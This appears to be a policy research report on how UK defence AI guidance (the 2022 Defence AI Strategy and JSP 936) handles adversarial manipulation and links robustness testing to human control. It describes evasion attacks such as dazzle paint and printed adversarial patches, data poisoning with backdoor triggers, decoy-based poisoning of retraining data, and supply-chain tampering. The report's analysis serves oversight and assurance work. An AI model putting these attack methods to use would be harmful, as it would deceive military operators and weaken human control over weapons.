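# Adversarial manipulation in UK, French and Australian defence AI ethics and assurance guidance

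## What adversarial manipulation is and how it could bear on human control

Adversarial manipulation is deliberate action by an enemy to make an AI system give wrong outputs. The enemy may act through the system's sensor inputs, its training data, or the suppliers of its parts. Armed forces use AI to pick out vehicles in drone footage and to sort large volumes of sensor data, so an enemy has good reason to try to manipulate these systems.

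The United Kingdom, France and Australia have each published guidance on the ethics and assurance of military AI (assurance means gathering evidence that a system is fit for its use). The British documents are the Defence AI Strategy of 2022 and JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's internal rules on dependable AI. France's are the opinions of a defence ethics committee, and Australia's is *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*. All of this guidance covers both technical reliability and human control, meaning the ways people direct, limit, supervise, approve or stop a system. It is less clear whether the guidance requires people to have more control over a system when tests show that an enemy can manipulate it.

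### Deceiving a system in use

An evasion attack changes what a working system senses so that the system misreads it. A current military example comes from Ukraine. Pictures of Russian Ural and KAMAZ trucks painted in bold black and white stripes began to circulate around the start of June 2026. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, an article on the defence news site The War Zone, links the paint to earlier schemes on Russian aircraft, which were meant to confuse missile seekers that match a camera view against a stored image.

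Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, explained the principle in RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*. Engineers feed an algorithm a very large number of labelled pictures, and it learns to associate colours, patterns, textures and gradients with the labels. A zebra-striped truck lacks the usual combination of these features. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, called such a vehicle "out of distribution", meaning unlike anything in the training pictures. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from his group at the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, uses "brittleness" for the underlying weakness, a recogniser's dependence on very specific features. None of these accounts measures how well the stripes work. Business Standard's *Russia's plan to 'dazzle' AI drones, algorithms to protect ground systems*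 relayed doubts that paint may make little difference to a thermal camera and that such bold stripes could make a truck easier for a human operator to spot.

Evasion can be cruder still. In Wavell Room's *Trust in AI for Operations*, Ben Fawcett, a former Royal Navy officer who works for a company selling AI-robustness tools, described an exercise in which US Marines tested an AI system for guarding a perimeter. Soldiers got past it by dressing as trees or hiding under a cardboard box. Fawcett thought the system was almost certainly a basic prototype. Crude methods are common outside the military too, according to Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They cite a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers found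 100 adversarial examples among them, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring, without mathematical optimisation.

Most laboratories study optimised patterns, and their results conflict. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) used a computer to design patches that lower a detector's confidence that it has found a vehicle, then printed the patches and tested them outdoors. In simulation, strips laid around the car worked best and cut the confidence score by up to 85.5% on average. Outdoors, a patch of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the roof worked better than the strips because it stayed in view. Woo and Lee assumed a "white-box" attacker, one who knows the target model completely. An enemy will rarely have that knowledge, but Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can instead build a substitute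 model, design the attack against it, and rely on the attack transferring to the real target.

*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) found a much weaker effect. It allowed only decals that would fit on a vehicle's flat upper surface, in colours that one particular printer could reproduce. Against one model that labels an image pixel by pixel, simulated success fell from 69% at altitudes of 19 to 30 metres to under 4% at 50 to 63 metres. Against four detectors that draw boxes around objects, the optimised decal never beat a control decal of the same size by more than 2.6 percentage points. A trial with real printed decals detected no effect, but it was small and could not exclude a success rate as high as 13.3%, above the 12.1% predicted by the simulation. By contrast, *VFACamou* (2026) reports that its wearable camouflage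 sharply lowers detection rates across eight detectors in drone reconnaissance while still looking natural to a person.

Sensor spoofing feeds a false signal to the receiver without altering the object being sensed. In June 2021, false tracks appeared on the Automatic Identification System, which ships use to broadcast their positions. H. I. Sutton reported for USNI News that the tracks placed the British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate Evertsen just off the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both ships in port at Odesa. No learned model was an obvious target, but any software that ranks threats from such tracks would take in the same false positions.

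### Corrupting a system before it enters service

Data poisoning corrupts training data so that the finished model misbehaves. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish poisoning that degrades a model overall, which ordinary performance checks usually reveal, from poisoning aimed at a few chosen cases. A "backdoor" is the hardest kind to test for. An attacker adds a small mark to some of the training images and changes their labels, and the model learns to give the wrong label to any image with the mark. Researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as the mark against face recognition systems. The model can still perform well on images without the mark, so a good score on clean test images is no evidence that the backdoor is absent.

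The documented cases are civilian, so a military example has to be hypothetical. Humphreys told RFE/RL that the answer to dazzle paint is to retrain the recogniser on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles. Russian forces could anticipate this. They control which vehicles carry stripes and where they stand, so they could paint stripes on a fleet of decoys and let Ukrainian drones photograph them. If the people labelling the pictures mistake the decoys for real vehicles, the new model will be trained on pictures the enemy staged. Research on industrial plants describes a similar attack. Plant operators often retrain their attack detectors on data from normal operation, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can imitate faulty sensor signals during that retraining so that a real attack later goes unnoticed.

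Supply-chain tampering happens before the user receives the system. Developers often start from a model that someone else has trained, and an attacker can offer one that contains a backdoor. The backdoor can survive the buyer's own further training, and it is hard to find because nobody can read a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) the way an auditor reads source code. In the best-known military case, which involved no AI, pagers that Israel had packed with explosives before they reached Hezbollah worked normally until they blew up across Lebanon in September 2024. A ministry that buys a pre-trained vehicle recogniser has a similar problem, because normal behaviour on delivery is little evidence that nobody has tampered with the model.

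### The state of defences

Vassilev and colleagues identify three defences that have held up against evasion. Adversarial training adds attacked images, correctly labelled, to the training set. Randomised smoothing takes the model's most likely answer over many noisy copies of an input, which gives a mathematical guarantee against small changes. Formal verification proves properties of the network directly, but it scales badly. The first two usually reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and Vassilev and colleagues conclude that building models that resist evasion and stay accurate "remains an open problem". Claimed defences also have a poor record. One team of researchers circumvented 13 by tailoring attacks to each one; the original evaluations had been too weak.

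In the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), a working group takes much the same view. It advises combining several remedies because no single one covers every vulnerability and some reduce the system's performance. A favourable test result therefore shows only how the system handled the attacks tried at the time.

### Why an enemy upsets ordinary failure rates

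Engineers are used to describing reliability with one number. The following figures are invented. A vehicle recogniser is right on 95% of ordinary images and on 20% of images carrying an enemy pattern. If the enemy marks 80% of its vehicles, accuracy is

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 20% = 19% + 16% = 35%.

The model has not changed since its acceptance test. The mix of images has, and the enemy sets the mix.

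The enemy also chooses which vehicles to mark. Suppose paint is scarce and only 20% of vehicles get the pattern. If the recogniser is 95% accurate on unmarked vehicles and 20% accurate on marked ones, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20% = 80%, which might look tolerable. But if the marked vehicles are the air-defence launchers and the unmarked ones are supply trucks, the recogniser identifies only one launcher in five, and the overall figure hides the failure that matters most to the commander.

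Repeated looks also stop helping. If ordinary errors were independent, three looks at the same truck would all fail about once in 8,000 times (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). But a painted pattern is still there on the second and third looks, so the errors share a cause, and the same is true for another drone running the same model.

The 20% figure should not be taken as typical. Shrestha and colleagues could hardly affect box-drawing detectors, and their success against the pixel-labelling model depended mostly on height and viewing angle. Their results support stating robustness findings more narrowly. Robustness is how well a system behaves on inputs outside those it was designed for, including enemy-made ones, though each country's guidance words it differently. A robustness finding here means any test or analysis result that shows how far a system can be manipulated. A useful finding specifies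 the attack, the sensor, the altitude and the model version. It also goes out of date quickly. Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly, until the other side retrains, after which the paint changes and the cycle repeats.

### Forms of human control

People can control a system before, during and after its use, and a robustness finding could alter any of these arrangements.

Before use, a commander can set limits on place, time and target type, for example by allowing attacks only on military trucks on one stretch of road for the next two hours. A bad finding might lead the commander to shorten the period or exclude a road that civilians share. Limits on target type can conflict with one remedy for dazzle paint, which is to make the recogniser more tolerant of odd-looking vehicles. De Cubber's warning to RFE/RL was about this kind of tolerance, which could lead a model trained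 on military buses to include school buses in the same category.

While a system is in use, a person can watch what it does and stop it if necessary. A finding might change how many systems one operator watches. A stricter arrangement requires a person to approve each action. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises drone strikes. The US-made Hornet drone, which Ukraine uses, reportedly has a "choose-and-forget" mode in which the operator selects an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone flies in to strike it. That kind of approval covers only the objects the operator considers. If stripes on a truck keep the AI from flagging it and the operator relies on the flags, the operator won't be asked to approve a strike on it.

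The demands on these arrangements are changing. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a Spanish translation of an article in The Economist, reports that most combat drones are still controlled by remote operators, whom paint is unlikely to fool. However, Ukraine aims to build 10 million drones this year, and AI is expected to take over more of the work, according to the article. Experiments are needed to measure how often people catch errors that an enemy has induced, which determines whether extra supervision helps.

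Finally, people can withdraw a system from use until someone has repaired and retested it, or keep it running in a degraded mode with the suspect functions switched off. Either way, they lose some or all of its functions, and an enemy may be content with that. Fawcett, writing in Wavell Room, argued that the real aim of manipulation is often to destroy trust, so that operators second-guess a system even when it is right.

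### The binding link, and five questions to find it

A binding link is a rule that requires a specific change in human control in response to a specific robustness finding. Under a hypothetical rule, if a recogniser identifies fewer than 60% of vehicles carrying a known enemy pattern, an operator must confirm every target with a second sensor until the recogniser is retested. An instruction to "take robustness into account when deciding on human oversight" would not be a binding link, because a reader could follow it without changing anything.

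The existing technical guidance does not set out how the results of attack tests should affect decisions about the use of AI or human control over it. Vassilev and colleagues deliberately leave out how organisations should decide on the use of AI in light of such evidence. They also make no recommendation on how much risk to accept, though they warn that managing these attacks may take measures beyond adversarial testing. The European Defence Agency's working group lists only technical remedies for evasion and poisoning, including monitoring the deployed model, training on manipulated examples and checking where data came from. Elsewhere, its guideline calls for a balance between the system's autonomy and human intervention, but it has no rule tying that balance to the result of an attack test.

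There is a fair case against binding links. The right response to a finding may be a new camera or a retrained model, and a fixed threshold invites developers to test against weak attacks. Against that, a finding that obliges nobody to act can sit in an engineering file while operators carry on under arrangements that someone approved before the test. The comparison of the three countries' documents does not assume that a binding link is always wise. It looks for one, and for the steps that would have to come before it, with five questions:

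1. Does the document name an enemy acting on the AI, as distinct from accidents, bad weather or poor data?
2. Does it require tests against such an enemy?
3. Does it set a pass mark?
4. Is it clear from the document who receives the finding and what they must do?
5. Does it require a change in human control?

The meaning of "require" depends on each text's status, and none is a statute. In the UK, JSP 936 is an internal directive that Ministry of Defence staff must follow, while the 2022 strategy is a statement of policy. The French committee's opinions are advice that the armed forces minister may decline, and the Australian *Method* is a technical report that does not bind the government or the armed forces.

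## The UK's 2022 Defence AI Strategy and policy statement

In June 2022 the UK's Ministry of Defence published its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* alongside a policy statement on using AI safely and ethically. The strategy is mostly a plan for adopting AI quickly, with chapters on skills, data, procurement and industry. Its warnings about enemies attacking British AI are much more detailed than anything in the policy statement, which contains most of the policy on human control. Very little in either document connects such attacks with human control.

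### Enemy attack as a security problem

In the strategy, the Ministry of Defence expected enemies to attack British AI by, for example, poisoning its data, corrupting hardware components in the supply chain, and interfering with communications and commands. It also expected them to try to undermine confidence in the systems, which Fawcett describes as the aim of manipulation. The examples do not include evasion. The ministry later wrote that it must harden AI against "cyber-attack and other manipulations", and evasion, such as painting a truck, would have to fall under "other manipulations".

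The ministry gave responsibility for these problems to security and warfare organisations. It planned a "joint warfare centre", at first a virtual network built around the Defence AI Centre (its hub for AI development) and the Joint Force Cyber Group. Scientists, intelligence staff and the services' own warfare centres would contribute, and the network would work with the National Cyber Security Centre and the National Cyber Force. No ethics body is listed among these participants. The ministry's stated ethical concerns about AI included fairness, bias, reliability and human responsibility, but not enemy interference. The ministry expected suppliers to keep up with work on AI safety and verification, but the strategy contains no separate research programme on models that resist attack.

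Two passages come closer to addressing human control. In the first, the ministry undertook to develop "reversionary modes", or fallback ways of working, and make them part of routine command and control. For example, a ship's crew might switch off an automatic classifier they no longer trust and go back to reading the radar themselves. That is a change in human control prompted by an attack, but the strategy does not specify what evidence should trigger the switch or who should order it.

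In the other passage, on escalation, the Ministry of Defence warned that AI-enabled forces might behave unexpectedly because of "cyber-attack or some other manipulation", and that reduced human involvement in operations could create spirals of violence. It proposed diplomatic remedies there (codes of conduct, confidence-building measures between states, and sharing good practice on testing and weapons reviews), but not closer supervision of systems that an enemy can manipulate.

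### Testing, and the pressure to move quickly

The ministry wanted new AI to be safe, robust, effective, cyber-secure and delivered fast enough to be useful, which for some algorithms meant within hours. The Defence AI Centre, the procurement agency, the Defence Safety Authority and the ministry's head office were to write a framework for testing and certification. The framework would cover the people in a human-machine team as well as the software, and testing would continue through a system's life.

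The Ministry of Defence based its approach to AI risk on a safety engineering principle called ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Those responsible for a system must keep reducing a risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it was worth. If tests showed that a painted pattern defeated a vehicle recogniser, and a second operator could remove most of the danger at low cost, ALARP would favour adding the operator. It would favour retraining the recogniser instead if that were cheaper and worked as well. The principle therefore encourages people to respond to a known weakness, but it doesn't determine whether the response should involve more human control.

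It is less certain that anyone would look for the weakness. The ministry told suppliers that testing "may need to consider" accidents, bias, misuse or adversarial interference, wording that doesn't oblige anyone to run an attack test. It expected suppliers to disclose limitations fully enough for later owners and operators to diagnose problems, and to remain accountable for a system through periodic stress testing. A supplier that found that a pattern fooled its recogniser would therefore be expected to tell the ministry. The strategy has no pass mark for such a test and no instruction on what the ministry should do with the result.

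The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a response, *The UK Defence AI Strategy*, the week after the strategy came out. Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues, who had commented on parts of earlier drafts of the strategy, welcomed its commitments on testing. But they asked how the ministry would balance deploying AI "at pace" with the need for fundamentally new ways of assuring it. They thought existing safety regimes would often be insufficient for modern AI, and that some uses might call for "strategic patience". They also wanted the ministry to set some red lines in advance and explain when it would decide that the risks of using AI outweighed the benefits.

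Delay is itself risky when an enemy is involved. If Humphreys is right that a paint scheme works only until the other side retrains, a force that needs a year to certify each new version of its recogniser will spend most of that year exposed. Fast retraining can therefore be part of the defence, but haste leaves testers little time to notice poisoned pictures. In a single sentence, the ministry promises to protect its data "from adversarial attack and manipulation" and says it wants to encourage "positive risk-taking". The strategy does not explain which aim takes priority when they conflict.

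### Five levels of autonomy

Near the front of the strategy is a diagram called the Autonomy Spectrum Framework, to which JSP 936 later refers. In the online edition, the Ministry of Defence describes it in words. It runs from manual operation to autonomy in five steps:

1. Human operated: a person operates the system.
2. Operator assistance: the system assists the operator.
3. Task autonomy: the system can independently carry out pre-set tasks that the operator starts.
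4. Conditional autonomy: the operator selects an action, which the system carries out under supervision in specified conditions.
5. Highly autonomous: the system makes independent decisions within goals that humans have defined.

Human control doesn't decline evenly from level to level, since supervision appears at level 4 but not at level 3. This would make the Hornet drone's reported "choose-and-forget" mode hard to place. It sounds like level 3, but if someone watches the drone's approach and can call it off, it sounds more like level 4.

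The framework also does not help anyone decide which level a system should have. The Ministry of Defence added only that the right level of oversight, verification and control would vary with the system's design, its mission and the operational context. An enemy's known use of dazzle paint is arguably part of the operational context, so a project team could reasonably move a recogniser from level 4 to level 2 in response. But a team that left it at level 4 would not have broken any rule in the strategy.

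### The reliability principle

The companion statement, the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), sets out five ethical principles for AI in defence. The ministry developed them with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, over 18 months of consultation with more than 100 experts and other stakeholders. Human-centricity means assessing a system's effects on everyone, including the targets of military action. Responsibility means that named people answer for a system and have clearly defined means of controlling it. Understanding means that the people who work with a system know enough about how it behaves. Bias and harm mitigation requires them to look for unintended harms and reduce them.

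The last principle is reliability: "AI-enabled systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure." A system must meet the criteria for its design and deployment and perform as expected, within acceptable limits. The ministry must regularly review and test those limits, particularly when a system continues to learn or moves to a new setting. Because of the military context and "the challenges of the information environment", systems must also be secure, and the ministry must take a robust approach to cybersecurity, data protection and privacy. The ministry adds that personnel can build trust in a system by understanding its performance and limits.

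The word "demonstrably" implies that someone must produce evidence. But the explanation never defines "robust" as a property of an AI system, and uses the word again only to describe the approach to cybersecurity. A soldier who paints stripes on a truck hasn't broken into a network or stolen data, so a recogniser could satisfy everything in the paragraph on security and still fail to recognise the truck. The requirement to perform as expected covers that failure if "expected" conditions include an enemy trying to cause it, but the Ministry of Defence didn't say whether they do. Its list of six key challenges for military AI includes unpredictable behaviour in new or complex environments, but also leaves out deliberate attack.

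### How the statement sets human involvement

The Ministry of Defence required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean supervising the system live or setting its operating limits beforehand. The ministry intended to decide the appropriate degree of autonomy and type of control case by case. In an annex on lethal autonomous weapons, it added that the UK has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. It also opposed any system that would operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout its life, arguing that such weapons could not satisfy international humanitarian law.

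The ministry does not always require live supervision because people may be too slow. A ship under attack from hypersonic missiles may need defences that detect the threat and fire faster than a person could react, and the ship might be lost if someone had to approve each shot. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers roughly 1.7 kilometres a second. If radar first detected it 25 kilometres away, the crew would have about 15 seconds to identify it and launch an interceptor, which would also need time to reach it.

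The Ministry of Defence wrote that constant live supervision "may act as an unnecessary and inappropriate constraint" on performance. Its only example is missile defence, which is a good argument against requiring such supervision in every case but does not fully support the statement's general wording, since a drone looking for parked trucks usually has more time. The statement also leaves out how missile defence is exposed to manipulation. If no one can check a target in the last seconds, any protection against a false radar track has to come from the equipment or from limits that people set in advance on when it may fire.

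### Where reliability and human control meet

Neither the statement's main passage on AI-enabled weapons nor its annex on autonomous weapons mentions the reliability principle by name, though the annex appeals to the ethical principles as a whole. The reliability principle's only cross-reference is to the principle of understanding, which provides a partial link to human control. Understanding may include knowing a system's "potential fail states" and the situations in which nobody should use it. An operator who has learned that stripes defeat the recogniser is better placed to distrust it. But this response depends on the operator's training and judgement and does not change the arrangements around the operator.

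The way the Ministry of Defence took advice may have contributed to the separation. An ethics advisory panel of outside experts and officials played a large part in drafting the principles, but the ministry says the panel was not involved in making policy on lethal autonomous weapons or AI safety.

The responsibility principle is the most closely connected to adversarial manipulation. It concerns "duty holders", the people who manage activities that could put lives at risk. A duty holder should accept responsibility for a system only if satisfied that they can exercise control "commensurate with the various risks". If tests show that a cheap pattern hides most vehicles from a recogniser, or makes school buses look like army trucks, the risk is greater than the duty holder believed. On a natural reading, they should then obtain more control or refuse the system.

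That reading depends on several things the statement doesn't supply. Someone has to run the attack test and pass the result to the duty holder, who then has to treat it as a change in risk and conclude that the existing control is no longer enough. The general duty is sensible, but the statement has no measure of when a control is enough, so two conscientious duty holders could reach opposite decisions from the same robustness finding. It is also unclear how the sentence applies to a weakness found a year later, because it concerns acceptance before deployment or use.

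### The Lords committee and the government's reply

A House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems examined these policies and published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. Parliament's press notice, *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*, urged the government to put its slogan of "ambitious, safe and responsible" into practice. The Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) lists the committee's conclusions alongside the government's answers.

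The committee doubted that anyone could test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, but thought it vital that only systems meeting sufficient standards of reliability and predictability enter use. It asked the government to write standards for testing them, including for resilience. A system that failed to meet the standards would stay out of service, however good its human supervision. The government agreed that testing must be rigorous and promised to review its standards and update them where necessary. It also accepted that a change in the operating environment might mean retraining a model and testing it again. New enemy camouflage could count as such a change, although the government did not mention it.

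The committee found human control difficult to define. It listed factors that included a system's complexity and transparency, the operator's training, and when, where and for how long the system is deployed. It also wanted operators to understand a system's limitations well enough to override it. The government accepted this but said operators don't need an engineer's knowledge. It refused to adopt the committee's definitions of fully and partially autonomous weapons because it feared that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a ban, including on systems that people had prevented from acting autonomously in practice.

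The committee's bluntest criticism was that the government was not doing enough to protect British systems from interference or attack. It observed that using a system unchallenged is quite different from using it against an enemy. In a one-paragraph reply, the Ministry of Defence cited the strategy's warnings about adversaries adopting and misusing AI, and said that significant work was under way to make its own systems resilient. Some of that work may be secret, but in its published reply the ministry named no test or standard that Parliament could use to judge it.

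Elsewhere in the reply, the Ministry of Defence explained "context" more fully than it had in 2022. The type and timing of human involvement depend on factors including the physical and digital environment, the "nature of possible threats" and "risks associated with system behaviour". A finding that an enemy can fool a recogniser would fit under any of these headings, so officials have clear grounds for taking it into account. However, the reply doesn't specify whether they should respond by increasing or reducing human involvement. The ministry suggested that a fight at sea or a high-speed air-defence system might justify more autonomy than a crowded city would. But threats include both a fast missile, which is a reason to remove a person from the decision, and a deceptive paint scheme, which may be a reason to put one back.

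Legal review is another possible route. International law requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful to use, and in the UK military lawyers carry out these reviews. Their assessments inform the instructions and authorities for using particular systems, according to a ministerial answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons*. A lawyer who knew that a pattern made a weapon confuse buses with trucks could therefore restrict where commanders may use the weapon. The Lords committee asked for set thresholds that would trigger a new review of weapons that keep learning. The Ministry of Defence replied that a new review would be appropriate if an update materially changed the weapon, but it set no threshold. An enemy's new paint scheme would change the weapon's input but not the weapon, so it would not obviously trigger a review on those terms.

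The reply also promised a new directive, the future JSP 936, to turn the principles into procedures. When the Lords debated the committee's report on 19 April 2024, the government's speaker gave the broader assurance that the ministry would always have context-appropriate human involvement "and, therefore, meaningful human control" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024). That inference is doubtful when an enemy is manipulating the system, because an operator who approves a strike based on a false identification is involved in the decision, but the enemy has helped to choose the target.

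## What JSP 936 requires

In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence published the directive that the government had promised the Lords, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (Joint Service Publication 936, or JSP 936). It turns the five ethical principles of 2022 into numbered instructions. Part 1 is the directive and Part 2 is guidance. In Part 1, the ministry is much more specific about enemy manipulation than it was in 2022, and it adds several duties on human control. The two groups of duties are connected mostly through risk management, so a bad test result can lead to more human control, but no paragraph requires this.

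The directive uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for good practice that staff ought to apply as far as they can. All ministry staff must apply the directive throughout a system's life. A vehicle recogniser for drone footage falls within its scope, since object detection for surveillance is the first example the ministry gives.

In practice, even a "must" in JSP 936 often means that a team has to either comply or answer for the risk of not complying. In its cover note, the Ministry of Defence describes the directive as "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan a route to compliance. Paragraphs 17 and 18 allow for the possibility that some AI may never meet every requirement, in which case the team must assess and manage the additional risk.

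The ministry does not appear to have replaced version 1.1. It undertook to review the directive at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026. A minister was still citing JSP 936 in January 2026, in a written answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Military Intelligence* (2026).

### Reliable, robust and secure

Paragraph 73 of JSP 936 defines "robust", which the 2022 policy statement did not. A robust AI copes with inputs "outside of its intended design" and reacts suitably. Reliability means that the system's behaviour achieves the intended outcomes within acceptable performance criteria, even if nobody can predict each output. Security includes protection against adversarial action, accidental data loss, and weaknesses that arise when AI components interact with the larger system. The ministry adds resilience, the ability to manage failure and recover from it.

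A truck in dazzle paint comes under both robustness and security, because it is an input the designers may not have planned for and also an enemy's deliberate act. Under paragraph 78, a team must define and demonstrate an appropriate response to "reasonably expected" inputs outside the design. Under paragraphs 79 and 80, it must also analyse security threats and put safeguards in place. The overlap is helpful as long as the engineers and the security staff don't each assume the other group is dealing with the paint.

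The requirements also depend heavily on how the team defines the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which it has designed the AI to work and shown that it performs acceptably. If the ODD includes striped trucks, the recogniser has to meet its performance targets on them. If the ODD leaves them out, paragraph 171 requires only that the recogniser behave safely when it encounters one. A recogniser that identified 20% of striped trucks would badly fail a 90% target, but it might still pass a test of safe behaviour by labelling the other 80% "unknown".

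The ministry lets each project set the boundary, within some limits. Requirements must describe the operating context, including the distribution of the data, and tests must cover boundary conditions and "realistic edge cases". Russian trucks with stripes began to appear in June 2026, so it would be hard to argue that a striped truck is unrealistic.

Paragraph 76 comes closest to setting a pass mark. Teams must set performance targets for the operating context and show that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. The Ministry of Defence sets no figure itself. It says in paragraph 6 that it will not provide a scale of dependability, and it leaves risk owners (the people who answer for a particular risk) to judge whether the evidence is good enough.

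### Looking for an enemy

JSP 936 gives its clearest instructions about adversaries near the end, in the section on security. Paragraph 197 requires security analyses to include the potential for adversaries to interfere with the AI's performance, for example with a misleading input that makes it give an incorrect output. This example describes an evasion attack without using the term, whereas the 2022 strategy did not include evasion among its examples. The analyses must also cover the security of the data used in development, because poisoned data can lead to unsafe behaviour later. Paragraph 196 requires teams to start work on such risks as early as practicable.

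Paragraphs 79 to 81 of JSP 936 use both "must" and "should". A team must analyse reasonable threats and vulnerabilities, and should extend the analysis to the development environment, supply chains and data chains. It must put guards and mitigations in place, and these should address every route of attack the analysis has found. It should reduce the "attack surface", the ways an enemy can attack the system, as far as is reasonably practicable. It must tell the risk owner about all remaining known vulnerabilities.

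Under JSP 936, a developer may leave a weakness in place if removing it would be impracticable, but must report it. This improves on the 2022 strategy because a particular person now has to receive the information. However, the duty covers only "known" vulnerabilities, so a team that tries only weak attacks will have little to report.

The directive relies heavily on records of where data came from to protect against poisoning. Paragraph 202 requires teams to assure and document the provenance of all training and test data, partly to ensure that an adversary has not introduced vulnerabilities into it. This is a sensible protection against datasets of unknown origin, but it would do less against the painted decoys imagined earlier, because every picture of them would have an accurate record of the drone, the date and the place.

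British teams may soon handle a lot of this kind of data. In August 2026 the UK became the first international partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, under a deal that allows it to train military AI on battlefield data, according to War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026). Under paragraph 113 of JSP 936, the Responsible AI Senior Officer, whom each major budget-holding part of the ministry must appoint, has to be satisfied that foreign data meets UK policy. Neither paragraph requires anyone to check who controlled the scene in a picture. Paragraph 157 comes closer by covering the accuracy of labels, but it is only a recommendation ("should").

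Paragraph 36 of the directive sets a separate rule for civilian robots and autonomous systems that contain AI. When the ministry buys one, the team must identify the "military delta", the gap between the conditions the product was designed for and those of military use, and then test for any drop in performance. The team should take particular note of the increased potential for malign action by an adversary. For instance, a detector that guides a delivery robot around parked cars would need new tests before it guided a supply vehicle past people with a motive to confuse it.

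The rule covers only robotic and autonomous systems. A commercial image recogniser on an analyst's computer falls into the directive's other class, digital systems, which has no equivalent paragraph. The general rule on suppliers partly fills this gap by requiring the same confidence in AI from outside the ministry as in AI made within it. A minister repeated this requirement in October 2025, in an answer republished in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025). Before anyone reuses an existing model, the risk owner must also have access to information about its known errors and weaknesses. This helps with ordinary defects, but a seller won't disclose a backdoor.

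### Evidence about behaviour under attack

Paragraphs 171 and 209 together in effect require teams to test against an enemy. Paragraph 171 requires them to demonstrate safe behaviour when the AI receives inputs from outside its ODD. Paragraph 209 requires assurance to cover the AI's behaviour wherever departures from the ODD may reasonably be expected, and the Ministry of Defence notes that in many defence applications an adversary may cause them. A team that can foresee dazzle paint must therefore show how its recogniser behaves when it encounters it. But the ministry doesn't specify a method of attack or how much effort testers should put in, and it doesn't require a separate team to play the enemy.

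A third paragraph, 193, is the only one to mention "adversarial environments" by name. It says that risk analyses "should" include the reasonably predictable behaviour of whatever the AI interacts with, in both adversarial and benign environments. This is the paragraph that would most directly prompt a team to think about how an enemy will respond to the system, for instance by repainting trucks after each retraining, but it is only a recommendation.

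Paragraph 209 also requires teams to consider carefully whether the system should "fail safe" or "fail operational" if an attack succeeds. A recogniser that failed safe might stop offering identifications and leave an operator to search the footage unaided. One that failed operational might carry on with fewer categories, reporting "vehicle" where it used to report "military truck". Both choices give people more work, but the paragraph is about the machine's behaviour and does not require anyone to check that the operator can handle it. Both also depend on a person or system detecting the failure, so a painted pattern that produced a confident wrong label might trigger neither.

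The security section comments on human intervention only once, in paragraph 195, where the ministry suggests that a system may need to defend and monitor itself "with minimal manual interference". This makes sense for an intrusion into a computer network, which can spread faster than people can respond, but less sense for a striped truck, which a person looking at the picture may recognise at once.

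### What the directive requires of people

The Ministry of Defence says in the cover note that its general policy is "grounded in the importance of meaningful human control", which people exercise through context-appropriate human involvement. For autonomous systems, a footnote to paragraph 35 says there must always be context-appropriate human involvement throughout the AI's life, and that it must achieve meaningful human control over the system's operation and effects. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, gives the British formula as "appropriate human oversight", which is not the directive's wording and omits the more demanding requirement, meaningful human control.

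The footnote is stricter than the assurance the government gave the Lords in April 2024, because it requires human involvement to achieve control rather than counting involvement itself as control. Someone inside the ministry could therefore argue that a system an enemy can easily manipulate does not satisfy the footnote. The argument would be hard to settle, because the directive does not define meaningful human control or provide a test for it.

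Several paragraphs require teams to work out what people will do. Paragraph 35 requires them to take into account that higher levels of autonomy usually leave less room for human decisions. If a system has several modes or levels of autonomy, paragraph 54 requires them to assess its impact on people in each. Paragraph 125 requires an analysis of how functions are divided between people and AI in every mode and level. This analysis is intended partly to show that humans remain accountable for the system's effects and in control of them, and to understand what people contribute to safety, performance and resilience.

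For a recogniser that can run at two levels, a good analysis under paragraph 125 could show that the same attack would do more harm at the higher level. At the lower level, the operator might watch all of the footage with the AI's labels drawn on top. At the higher level, the operator might see only the vehicles that the AI had flagged. If paint stopped the AI from flagging a truck, the operator could still see the truck at the lower level but not at the higher one. However, the paragraph does not mention enemies, and teams can complete the analysis without any attack test results.

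Paragraph 58 is the most promising place for a link. For every agreed context of use, the team must set out where humans are involved and who is ultimately responsible. If contexts of use change, it must re-examine how people exert control. An enemy's new paint scheme could count as a change of context. Paragraph 6 supports that reading because it treats the environment as part of the context on which a system's dependability rests. On a narrower reading, a context of use changes only when the user decides to do something new, such as moving the recogniser from open country to a city. Repainted trucks would not count, because the mission, the drone and the operator are the same. The ministry could add a sentence saying which reading it intends.

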